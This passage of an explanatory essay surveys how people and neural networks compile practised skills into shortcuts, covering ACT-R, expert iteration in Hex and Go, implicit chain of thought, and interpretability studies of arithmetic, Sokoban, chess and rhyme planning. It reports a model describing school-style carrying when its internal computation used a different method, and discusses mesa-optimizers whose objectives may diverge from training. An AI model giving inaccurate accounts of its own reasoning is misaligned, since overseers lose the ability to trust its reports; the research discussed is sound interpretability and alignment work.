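Luchins then gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a goal of 25. The formula gives 42 here, so only the simple solution, 28 − 3, works. Of those who had practised, 64% failed to solve it, compared with 5% of the others.

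Soar would behave much like Luchins's practised participants on the problems that both methods solve. If Soar had a chunk for the long formula, the chunk would fire, there would be no impasse and Soar would never consider 23 − 3. The parallel is weaker for the last problem, where the long formula fails. A correct chunk would not match, so Soar would reach an impasse and start searching, whereas most of the practised participants remained stuck.

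More than half of the people Luchins warned with the words "Don't be blind" found the simpler method, so the effect is not simply an inability to see the alternative. Expertise doesn't necessarily make it worse, either. In 2008, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave chess players a position with a familiar checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Many strong players found only the familiar one, but the very best were the least affected.

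The same researchers also tracked players' eye movements. Players who had found the familiar checkmate sincerely said they were looking for a shorter one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. Asking them how they were deciding would therefore have given a misleading answer.

### Practised skills and verbal access

ACT-R, the psychologist John Anderson's cognitive architecture, offers one explanation of why practised skills can be hard to describe. Like Soar, it has production rules, but it stores instructions and other facts separately in a declarative memory. A beginner retrieves these facts one at a time and uses general rules to act on them, often repeating the instructions under their breath. With practice, the learner forms new rules that do the same task without retrieving the facts. Anderson called this process knowledge compilation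 in 1982.

Suppose a person has to type 7 whenever the word "vanilla" appears. At first, one rule requests the digit that goes with the word, memory returns the pair "vanilla, 7", and a second rule types the digit. ACT-R can combine the two rules and the retrieved pair into a single rule that types 7 when the word is "vanilla". The new rule doesn't retrieve the pair, so the pair is no longer available to report while the person acts.

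Compilation in ACT-R differs from chunking in Soar in two respects. The new rule competes with the old ones and usually takes over only after ACT-R has formed it several times. The fact also stays in declarative memory, though if nothing else uses it, it can become so hard to retrieve that the model loses practical access to it.

Experiments confirm that people can do things they can't describe, but forgetting isn't always the reason. In *What Skilled Typists Don't Know About the QWERTY Keyboard* (2014), Snyder and colleagues asked people who typed about 72 words a minute to fill in the letters on a picture of a blank keyboard. The typists placed only about 15 letters correctly on average. Another group, who had just learned to type on an unfamiliar keyboard, placed only about 17 correctly. The second group seems never to have memorized most of the layout in a form they could report, so practice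 had little of that knowledge to compile away.

Beilock and Carr found a different pattern among golfers in 2001. Expert golfers gave fuller descriptions than novices of how to putt in general, but shorter descriptions of the putt they had just made. When the experts used an oddly shaped, weighted putter, their descriptions of individual putts became longer. The odd putter seems to have worked like Robo-Soar's forced impasse, by making the golfers attend to steps they no longer needed to think about. But the longer descriptions were of putting with the odd putter, and the golfers may have putted differently with their own.

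## Shortcuts in trained neural networks

Training can leave a neural network with a skill but no accurate account of the steps behind it, much as practice can for a person. Researchers do this deliberately in two kinds of training. In one, a search program chooses moves in a game and the network learns to predict the program's choices. In the other, a language model learns to write out the steps of a calculation, and researchers then remove the steps until it gives only the answer. Networks also learn unintended shortcuts, because ordinary training rewards right answers however the network reaches them.

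### Learning to predict a search

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called the first kind of training expert iteration. They tried it on Hex, a board game in which each player places stones to connect two opposite sides. The "expert" was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulated 10,000 games from the current position and then played the move it had tried most often. In each simulation, it first chose moves by how well they had done so far, with a bonus for moves it had rarely tried, and then played at random to the end of the game. The "apprentice" was a neural network that chose a move without looking ahead.

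Training repeats four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position.
3. The apprentice learns to predict the outcome of these searches.
4. The improved apprentice guides the expert's next searches, which makes the expert stronger.

The outcome of a search contains more than the chosen move. Suppose the search tries one move 4,900 times and another 4,800 times. A network that learns only the chosen move treats the other as a mistake, while a network that learns the visit counts can tell that the two are almost equally good. In Hex, both kinds of network failed to predict the expert's move about 47% of the time, but the one that learned from visit counts was about 50 Elo points stronger. (On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time.)

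With more training, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, so a single pass through the network was about as good as 10,000 simulations. Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search. Each move got a bonus of 100 × p / (n + 1), where p is the probability the network gave it and n is the number of times the search had already tried it. A move with a probability of 0.3 therefore starts with a bonus of 30, which shrinks to 0.3 after 99 tries, so the simulation results eventually outweigh the network's prediction. The guided search won 97% of its games against the original one. A search with twice as many simulations but no network won only 56%.

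DeepMind independently developed the same loop for Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and knew only the rules. Its network produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of who will win, v. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual winner and π is the share of visits the search gave each move. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalizes low probabilities for moves the search favoured, and the third keeps the weights small. Soar can form a chunk from one subgoal, but the final version of AlphaGo Zero learned from 29 million games.

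AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders surprisingly late in training. A ladder is a forced capturing sequence in Go that can run across the whole board. It is among the first things human players learn, since they can follow it one simple step at a time. AlphaGo Zero possibly took longer because a single stone on the far side of the board can change the result, which makes a ladder hard to judge without playing it out move by move.

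### How much of the search the network keeps

The Hex network matched its teacher, but the teacher was a fairly weak search that finished its games with random moves. Networks that imitate stronger searches usually perform much worse than those searches.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured the gap in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on about 15 billion move evaluations from Stockfish 16, a leading chess program. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. To play, a transformer estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, but nobody programmed it to consider the opponent's replies.

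The table shows Elo ratings with and without search. The Go ratings are on a different scale from the chess ratings.

| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 |
| Largest transformer (chess) | 2,299 | 2,711 (its teacher, Stockfish) |

By the usual Elo formula, the transformer should score about 8.5% against its teacher, and AlphaGo Zero's network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

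The transformer solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data, so the transformer's skill can't come from memorizing positions.

Newer networks play better chess in a single pass. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network on games in which Leela Chess Zero had examined 600 positions per move. The network picked moves directly, without comparing the resulting positions, and reached a rating of 2,374. It used less than 2% of the computation of Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer, which they rated at 2,299.

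Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested this network on positions with a forced checkmate, where it had to choose a winning move at every turn. The last column below is an estimate of how often it got the first move right, assuming the rest of each puzzle was as hard as a typical shorter puzzle.

| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved | First move right (estimate) |
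|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Longer puzzles offer more chances to make a mistake, but the estimates suggest that the first move also becomes harder to find as the checkmate gets further away. A search would help most in those puzzles.

When the network failed a puzzle from a broader set, the winning move was its second choice 71% of the time. Miłosz and colleagues then trained it further by having it play against itself without search. They did this partly because its original training games came from a program that searched, and a network playing without search makes different mistakes and so reaches different positions. The new training raised its success on four-move checkmates from 77% to 81%, but raised its overall playing strength by at most about 17 points.

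Training the network on puzzles alone had a very different effect. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it became about 260 Elo points weaker and lost 730 of 1,000 games against its earlier version. Someone who tested it only on puzzles would have concluded that it had improved.

The ratings also depend on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer was rated 2,895 in fast online games against people but only 2,299 in a tournament against programs. Miłosz and colleagues therefore avoid the word "grandmaster", and note that nobody has tested these networks in the slower games of classical chess.

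### Removing the written steps

Language models usually do better on difficult problems if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained models to keep much of this benefit without writing the steps.

For 12 × 34, a model first learns to write the partial products, 48 and 360, and then the answer, 408. It writes the digits of each number in reverse order, which makes the calculation easier. The researchers then delete the first symbol of the working from the training examples and continue training. Once the model has adjusted, they delete the next symbol, and so on until only the question and the answer remain.

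Each deletion suddenly changes what the model has to predict, which can destabilize training. In about 2% of cases, Deng and colleagues removed a few extra symbols ahead of schedule to make the next stage less abrupt. They also reset the training algorithm's record of recent changes after each deletion. The models did worse when either precaution was omitted, when the symbols were removed twice as fast, or when the deletions started from the end of the working.

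GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 117 million weights, learned in this way to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. Without training on written steps, it got none right. Writing out the steps takes about 246 symbols per problem, so leaving them out made the model 11 times faster.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, were much less even:

| Model | Writes the steps | Steps removed in training | Never trained on steps |
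|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 35% | 17% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |

Phi-3 was the best of the four models when it wrote out the steps, but lost nearly all of that advantage without them. A model that reasons well in writing may therefore be unable to do the same reasoning internally.

GPT-2 Small could not absorb all the steps of multiplying eleven-digit numbers. With only some of the steps absorbed, it still got more than 70% of the answers right and was four times as fast as when it wrote out the full working.

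These figures come from problems like those in the training data. Each multiplication set contained only numbers of one length, so we can't tell from the 99% how the model would do if one number were shorter. We also can't tell whether the model still computes the partial products internally. A reader can check 48 and 360 when a model writes them out, but can't see where the error occurred in a wrong answer given without working.

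*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method, which trained one network to predict the internal activity of another that wrote out its steps. With GPT-2 Small, it scored 10% on five-digit multiplication, compared with 95% for the newer method. Later systems replaced the written steps with a series of internal ones. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), a system called Coconut learns these internal steps from the final answer alone, while CODI learns from a whole chain of reasoning at once. SIM-CoT trains each internal step separately, which makes training more stable.

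### Shortcuts through long sequences

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the steps in the reasoning it has to reproduce. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how this is possible. A finite automaton is a machine that is always in one of a limited number of states and updates its state with each instruction it reads. One example is a lamp with two states, on and off, and two instructions, "switch" and "leave".

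The obvious way to find the final state is to carry out the instructions one by one. Pairs of instructions can also be combined without knowing whether the lamp was on. For example, "switch, switch" has the same effect as "leave", and "switch, leave" has the same effect as "switch". One layer can reduce eight instructions to four, the next can reduce four to two, and a third can reduce two to one. For 100 instructions this takes seven layers.

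Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can handle every finite automaton in this way, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. For many automata, they can do even better:

- For the lamp, one layer is enough. It counts the "switch" instructions and checks whether the total is odd.
- For a walker in a corridor who stops at the walls, two layers are enough, however long the corridor or the walk.
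- For a large class called solvable automata, the number of layers depends on the number of states but not on the length of the sequence.
- For the remaining automata, such as one that tracks every possible rearrangement of five objects, a fixed number of layers is almost certainly not enough. If it were, two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different, TC⁰ and NC¹, would be the same.

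These proofs show that good shortcuts exist, but training might not find them. The researchers therefore trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 instructions. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs usually reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Individual runs were unstable, and some got worse as training continued.

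The shortcuts failed when the sequences changed. In the lamp task, half the training instructions were "switch", and accuracy fell when the researchers made switches more or less common. The network had probably learned to count the switches and remember which totals were odd, instead of learning a rule for all numbers. Only about one random sequence in two billion contains 80 or more switches out of 100, so a million training examples would almost certainly include none. When the researchers sorted the test sequences by number of switches, the network did badly on totals that were rare or absent in training.

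Longer sequences caused similar failures. A recurrent network, which applies the same calculation to each instruction in turn, remained perfectly accurate. So did a transformer that wrote down the state after every instruction and attended mostly to what it had just written. Writing out the steps, the reverse of what Deng and colleagues did, made the transformer reliable again but also slow.

The theoretical shortcuts are exact, so the errors come from learning them incompletely. Liu and colleagues could examine the internal workings of only a few simple networks, and they did not establish how most of the others worked. In the corridor task, parts of the network located the last wall the walker had reached, as the proof suggested.

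### Arithmetic from many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examines the internal computations that general-purpose language models use to answer questions such as "226 − 68 =". Its main example is Llama3-8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

The researchers first looked for the parts of the model that mattered. They ran it on one sum, replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different sum, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. This identified a small set of parts, called a circuit. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activity, the model's score for the correct answer still averaged 96% of its normal level.

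They then examined individual neurons, each of which produces one of the numbers in a layer's activations. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's performance. Many responded to a simple pattern. One, for example, became active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range.

Several rules of this kind can together give an answer that no single one gives. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers that end in 8, and a third boosts answers below 165. The only answer all three boost is 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their automatic test sorted 91% of the most important neurons into at least one type of rule.

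To check that the model used these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on the sums covered by those neurons' rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other sums. The model still got most of the covered sums right because other rules supported the same answers.

The model also made mistakes on numbers within its normal range. The sums it got wrong matched more rules on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected them to match too few. However, the rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer in the sums it got wrong. Reading the rules one at a time would therefore not be enough to predict an error, because errors depend on how strongly all the rules respond.

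Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the rules had replaced an earlier, more general method. They examined saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of training. The rules already produced most of its arithmetic in the earliest copy that could do sums well, and the model added to them gradually. So there was no sign that it had first learned a step-by-step method and then compiled it into rules.

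People chose the types of rule, and a neuron counted as an example of a type if its pattern overlapped with the expected one by more than 60%. The researchers warn that models might work differently if they process numbers digit by digit, since the methods people learn at school depend on separating the digits.

### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. Their method, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of a model with easier-to-interpret components that imitate them. The researchers can then follow how features, which are recognizable patterns in the model's activity, affect one another as the model produces an answer.

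The model worked on the sum in two ways at once. One group of features estimated its size, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. Another group computed only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. They also traced the model's activity on this longer prompt and found the same features as before, with no sign that it had carried a 1.

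The explanation describes a correct way to add, so readers couldn't tell from it that the model had used a different method. The researchers attribute this mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while training adjusted its weights to produce correct sums by whatever method worked. Unlike an expert golfer, who may once have known the steps of a putt, this model may never have added by carrying digits internally.

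A simple heuristic inside a network can apply widely. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also became active when the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

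This evidence is detailed but covers only a few examples. The replacement components only approximate the original model, although interventions such as the one on the journal's date support the results obtained with them. The mismatched explanation concerns one sum, so it shows that such explanations can be wrong but not how often they are.

### When training produces a general algorithm

Other networks have learned methods that look much more like a single algorithm. One case is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock. With a limit of 10, 5 + 7 = 2. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) summarizes a 2023 finding by Neel Nanda and colleagues that a small network had learned to solve such problems by rotation.

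Suppose the numbers 0 to 9 are spaced around a circle, 36 degrees apart, so 5 is at 180 degrees and 7 is at 252 degrees. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2. The same calculation works for every pair of numbers, so the network doesn't need a separate rule for each.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related method in three mid-sized language models. These models represent numbers on a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating positions on it, a method called the "Clock" algorithm. The paper's interventions showed that the helix strongly affects addition and subtraction and plays a part in multiplication and division.

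This account and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same thing, though they seem to contradict each other. On the circle above, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding these angles gives one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 could get its information from this rotation and still look like a simple rule when examined alone. Nikankin and colleagues similarly argued that the circular patterns found in an earlier study were only part of a larger mechanism with many kinds of rules.

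The difference matters for numbers that were not in the training data. If the model stores a separate result for each pair of last digits, it can add 6 + 9 correctly and still get 7 + 9 wrong. An error in a shared rotation would affect many sums at once and might be easier to notice.

Researchers can sometimes settle the question completely for small networks. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer to add whole numbers and verified its entire algorithm, including rare cases that training often neglects.

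Long carries show why those cases need special attention. In 44,445 + 55,555 = 100,000, the 1 carried from the last column passes through all the others. With random digits, this happens only when the two numbers' last digits add up to at least 10 and each of the other four pairs adds up to 9. The probability is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about one in 22,000. A test of 1,000 random sums, the size of Deng and colleagues' multiplication tests, would have less than a 5% chance of including one of these cases, so a network could get all such sums wrong and still have a perfect score.

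## Search inside trained neural networks

A network that plays a game well has to choose between possible moves, and it may rely on heuristics, search or both to do so. Addition doesn't require such choices once a network has learned a general method, because every sum has one right answer.

### What counts as search

A network searches in the full sense when it represents future steps, compares alternatives, and bases its choice on that comparison. It can represent future steps without comparing alternatives. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which produces several whole or partial plans, evaluates them and selects the best. A network that represents only the moves it is about to make has a plan, but a heuristic may have produced that plan.

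In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) similarly distinguished optimizers from heuristics. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a good design. Likewise, training can search for good weights and produce a network that only applies heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that does its own searching a mesa-optimizer.

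A mesa-optimizer has its own objective, which may differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and we can't tell which from its performance in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things could find an efficient route to one of those objects instead of a door.

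Hubinger and colleagues used a toy model to ask when training would produce search. Training can spend P bits of optimization on N situations that each need a different policy, where one bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching for itself takes f(x) of the total, and training spreads the rest over the N situations as heuristics. Each situation then gets

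(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search ability takes ten bits of training. With five situations, heuristics alone provide 200 bits for each, and search alone provides 100. With 100 situations, heuristics provide only 10 bits for each, and search still provides 100. Varied tasks therefore favour search. Pressure to keep the network simple should favour it too, while pressure to answer quickly should favour heuristics.

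Search is hard to distinguish from heuristics in practice. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition, and that a system might pursue a coherent goal without search, or search without pursuing one. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) preferred to judge planning by behaviour, because a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly would show the same foresight as the planner. Search and heuristics also overlap, since A* uses a heuristic to decide which path to extend.

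The mechanism still matters, because an imitation that is nearly perfect on familiar problems may fail on others. For example, the transformers that tracked a lamp's switches failed when the number of switches was unusual.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The most detailed evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push, such as one that traps a box in a corner, can make a level unsolvable.

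Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network called DRC to play Sokoban. It learned from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. Its best-known version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of ordinary test levels. When the researchers made it wait at the start of a level, its success rate on harder levels rose by about 5%. A program that searches would benefit from extra time, but so might a network that needs several passes to apply its heuristics to the whole board.

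Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the inside of a network of this type in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Each layer has 32 numbers for each square of the board. One probe used the numbers for a single square to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another used them to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so their success did not come simply from the layout. The predictions across the whole board formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

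Activity that merely correlates with future moves could produce the same result, so Bush and colleagues also intervened. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's signal for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its signal for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random signals of similar strength.

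| Layer | Agent's route: probe signals | Agent's route: random signals | Box's route: probe signals | Box's route: random signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The activity clearly affects what the agent does. This alone doesn't prove that the activity is a plan, because a "never" signal might just repel the agent from each square as it arrives. But in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the route read by the probes also changed, even though the researchers had marked only the first step of the long route.

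The agent's plans improved when it had extra time to compute. When it had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers, the probes became steadily better at predicting its later moves. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting only once the probes could reliably decode its plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, using standard levels instead of specially designed ones. They measured how well each probe predicted the future. They also measured how often changing the activity a probe read made the agent's behaviour change to match. Both missed and false predictions lower the F1 score in the table.

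| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful interventions, average | Successful interventions, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case counts an intervention as successful if the box or agent could be sent in any one of the three other directions. The box interventions tended to fail when they would have left a box stuck, which suggests that consequences have some influence on the network's choices. The third row shows that a probe can predict the next box fairly well from the network's activity even though changing that activity hardly ever changes which box comes next.

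At that point, Taufeeque and colleagues had found no sign that the network held several plans at once or gave each one a value. They concluded, with low confidence, that it had a plan but did not search.

### How the Sokoban network chooses a route

A year later, a study of the network's weights found the missing comparison. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, discovered that they didn't need probes, because individual channels already showed the routes. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer keeps for every square. One channel, for example, is high on squares where a box will move right. The network builds a route as follows:

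1. It marks short stretches of route next to the boxes and targets.
2. On each pass, its weights extend these stretches, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these values back along the route, which erases the last few steps of a dead end and lets another route form.
4. If two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

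The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes for one box. Both routes appeared at first, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes remained active.

They also tested whether the network needed the 59 of its 96 channels that carried routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Interventions on the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than interventions with the earlier probe. For the agent's own movement, the success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. The earlier probes had relied partly on channels that only correlated with the plan.

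This is strong evidence that the network does more than recognize patterns. The researchers identified the weights that extend a route, abandon it and choose between two alternatives, and they found the same mechanisms in four other training runs. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 also let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. But the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels, and their account covers only part of the network.

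Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. It certainly represents future steps and chooses between routes, but its objective is harder to identify. Training penalized the agent for every step, yet how strongly the network represents a route doesn't reflect the route's length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because the segments extending from the box and from the target meet sooner. The researchers could exploit this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

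The network qualifies as a mesa-optimizer if competition between routes is enough to represent an objective. The case is much weaker if the definition requires the network to calculate a separate score for each plan. Hubinger and colleagues' phrase "explicitly represented" could mean either.

### Look-ahead in chess

The Sokoban network works on a small board and can reuse its layers. Leela Chess Zero's network is much larger, with 109 million weights, and passes each position through its 15 layers only once. It learned from the results of an external search, but researchers can switch that search off to study how the network chooses a move by itself.

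Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for future moves in the activations of the chess network Leela. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves.

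The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could test the squares one at a time. They altered one detail of a position, ran the network on both versions, and copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run. They chose alterations that greatly affected Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's, to exclude simple heuristics that both networks might have learned.

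In the middle layers, the third move's destination square was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations of the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, had an average effect that would reduce that probability only from 50% to about 37%.

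Information then travels back to the first move. Transformers have attention heads, which pass information between positions, here squares. One head often passed information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting this single connection, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

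Leela might still have recognized a familiar checkmating pattern and stored its parts on the squares involved. The interventions show that the stored information causally affects the move. The comparison with the weaker network rules out patterns that both networks learned, but Leela may have learned subtler ones.

Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Some of Leela's attention heads connect squares a knight's move apart, and others connect squares a rook or bishop could move between. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's destination square through the heads that match the moves of the piece that would be standing there. In 60% of the puzzles, this cut the odds of the best move to less than a quarter. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. So the network seems to work out what the piece could do after it has moved.

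Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead, but they studied only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares lines.

### How far Leela looks, and whether it compares

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer puzzles and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move they did only somewhat better than probes on an untrained network. The effects also varied widely between types of position.

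The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found also passed back information from the fifth move. Whether it did depended on how the moves' destinations were related, and the same relationships seemed to matter early and late in a line. A mechanism that works at several depths is more like look-ahead than a collection of memorized positions. But disturbing the squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect, even though a chess search depends on those replies. Jenner and colleagues had noticed this too, and suggested that the replies in such puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

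Cruz looked for signs that Leela compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Disturbing the square of the third move in line B often made Leela more likely to play A, and disturbing the one in line A often made it more likely to play B. So Leela represents how both lines continue and uses both to choose its move.

This may be a very simple comparison. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so anything that weakens B makes A more likely, even if the network evaluates the two lines separately. Comparing separate evaluations is a legitimate way to search, but a network that scored each move by heuristics would also make A more likely when B's score fell. The evidence for search here is that the disturbed square belonged to a later move. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish planning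 from sophisticated pattern matching.

Even on the more generous reading, the experiments show Leela's network looking a few moves ahead along one or two lines, whereas a conventional chess program with an external search can examine hundreds or thousands of positions.

### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming couplet is a convenient way to test whether a language model, which writes one token at a time, represents words it has not yet written. The last word of the second line has to fit both the rhyme and the sentence leading up to it.

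In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku whose lines ended with "grab it" and "rabbit". Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had guessed that the model would write word by word, without much forethought.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". In another experiment, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. The same intervention had no effect at other positions. The features therefore influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it.

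Later studies made that second influence part of the definition. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, which creates a representation of the later word, from backward planning, which uses it to choose the words in between. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test, in which a feature must encode a future token, and suppressing that feature must change both the next token and at least one other token on the way. A model that represents a rhyme in advance but doesn't use it to choose the earlier words would fail this test.

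*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* describes a simpler case. A model about to write "accountant" first has to write "an" instead of "a". Some models have features for "accountant" that affect this choice, and removing them changes the output. When writing couplets, the models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

Model size seems to matter. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers altered the rhyme features and measured how soon the second line departed from the original. Language models often choose words partly at random, so the line would vary somewhat anyway. The intervention changed the line more than this randomness did in models with 8 and 14 billion weights, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

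*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tests most directly whether a model uses the information. Ma and Rui examined models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But changing those activations affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line when producing the rhyming word. In Gemma-3-27B, the line break replaced that word as the source of the rhyme around layer 30, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the transfer.

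For every model but one, the rival reading was correct, because the activations at the line break predicted the rhyme but the model didn't use them. *What's the plan?* seems to give more support for planning, since its interventions could change the rhyme in many of the 23 models it covers. The two results may be compatible, because adding a strong artificial signal can show that a model is able to use information, while replacing its ordinary activations shows whether it normally does.

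These experiments also provide little evidence about search. Nobody has shown that a model with both "rabbit" and "habit" available works out a line for each and chooses the better one. It may instead settle on a rhyme by association and then write a line that ends with it. The models tested are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the trend with size can only suggest what the leading models do.

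### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

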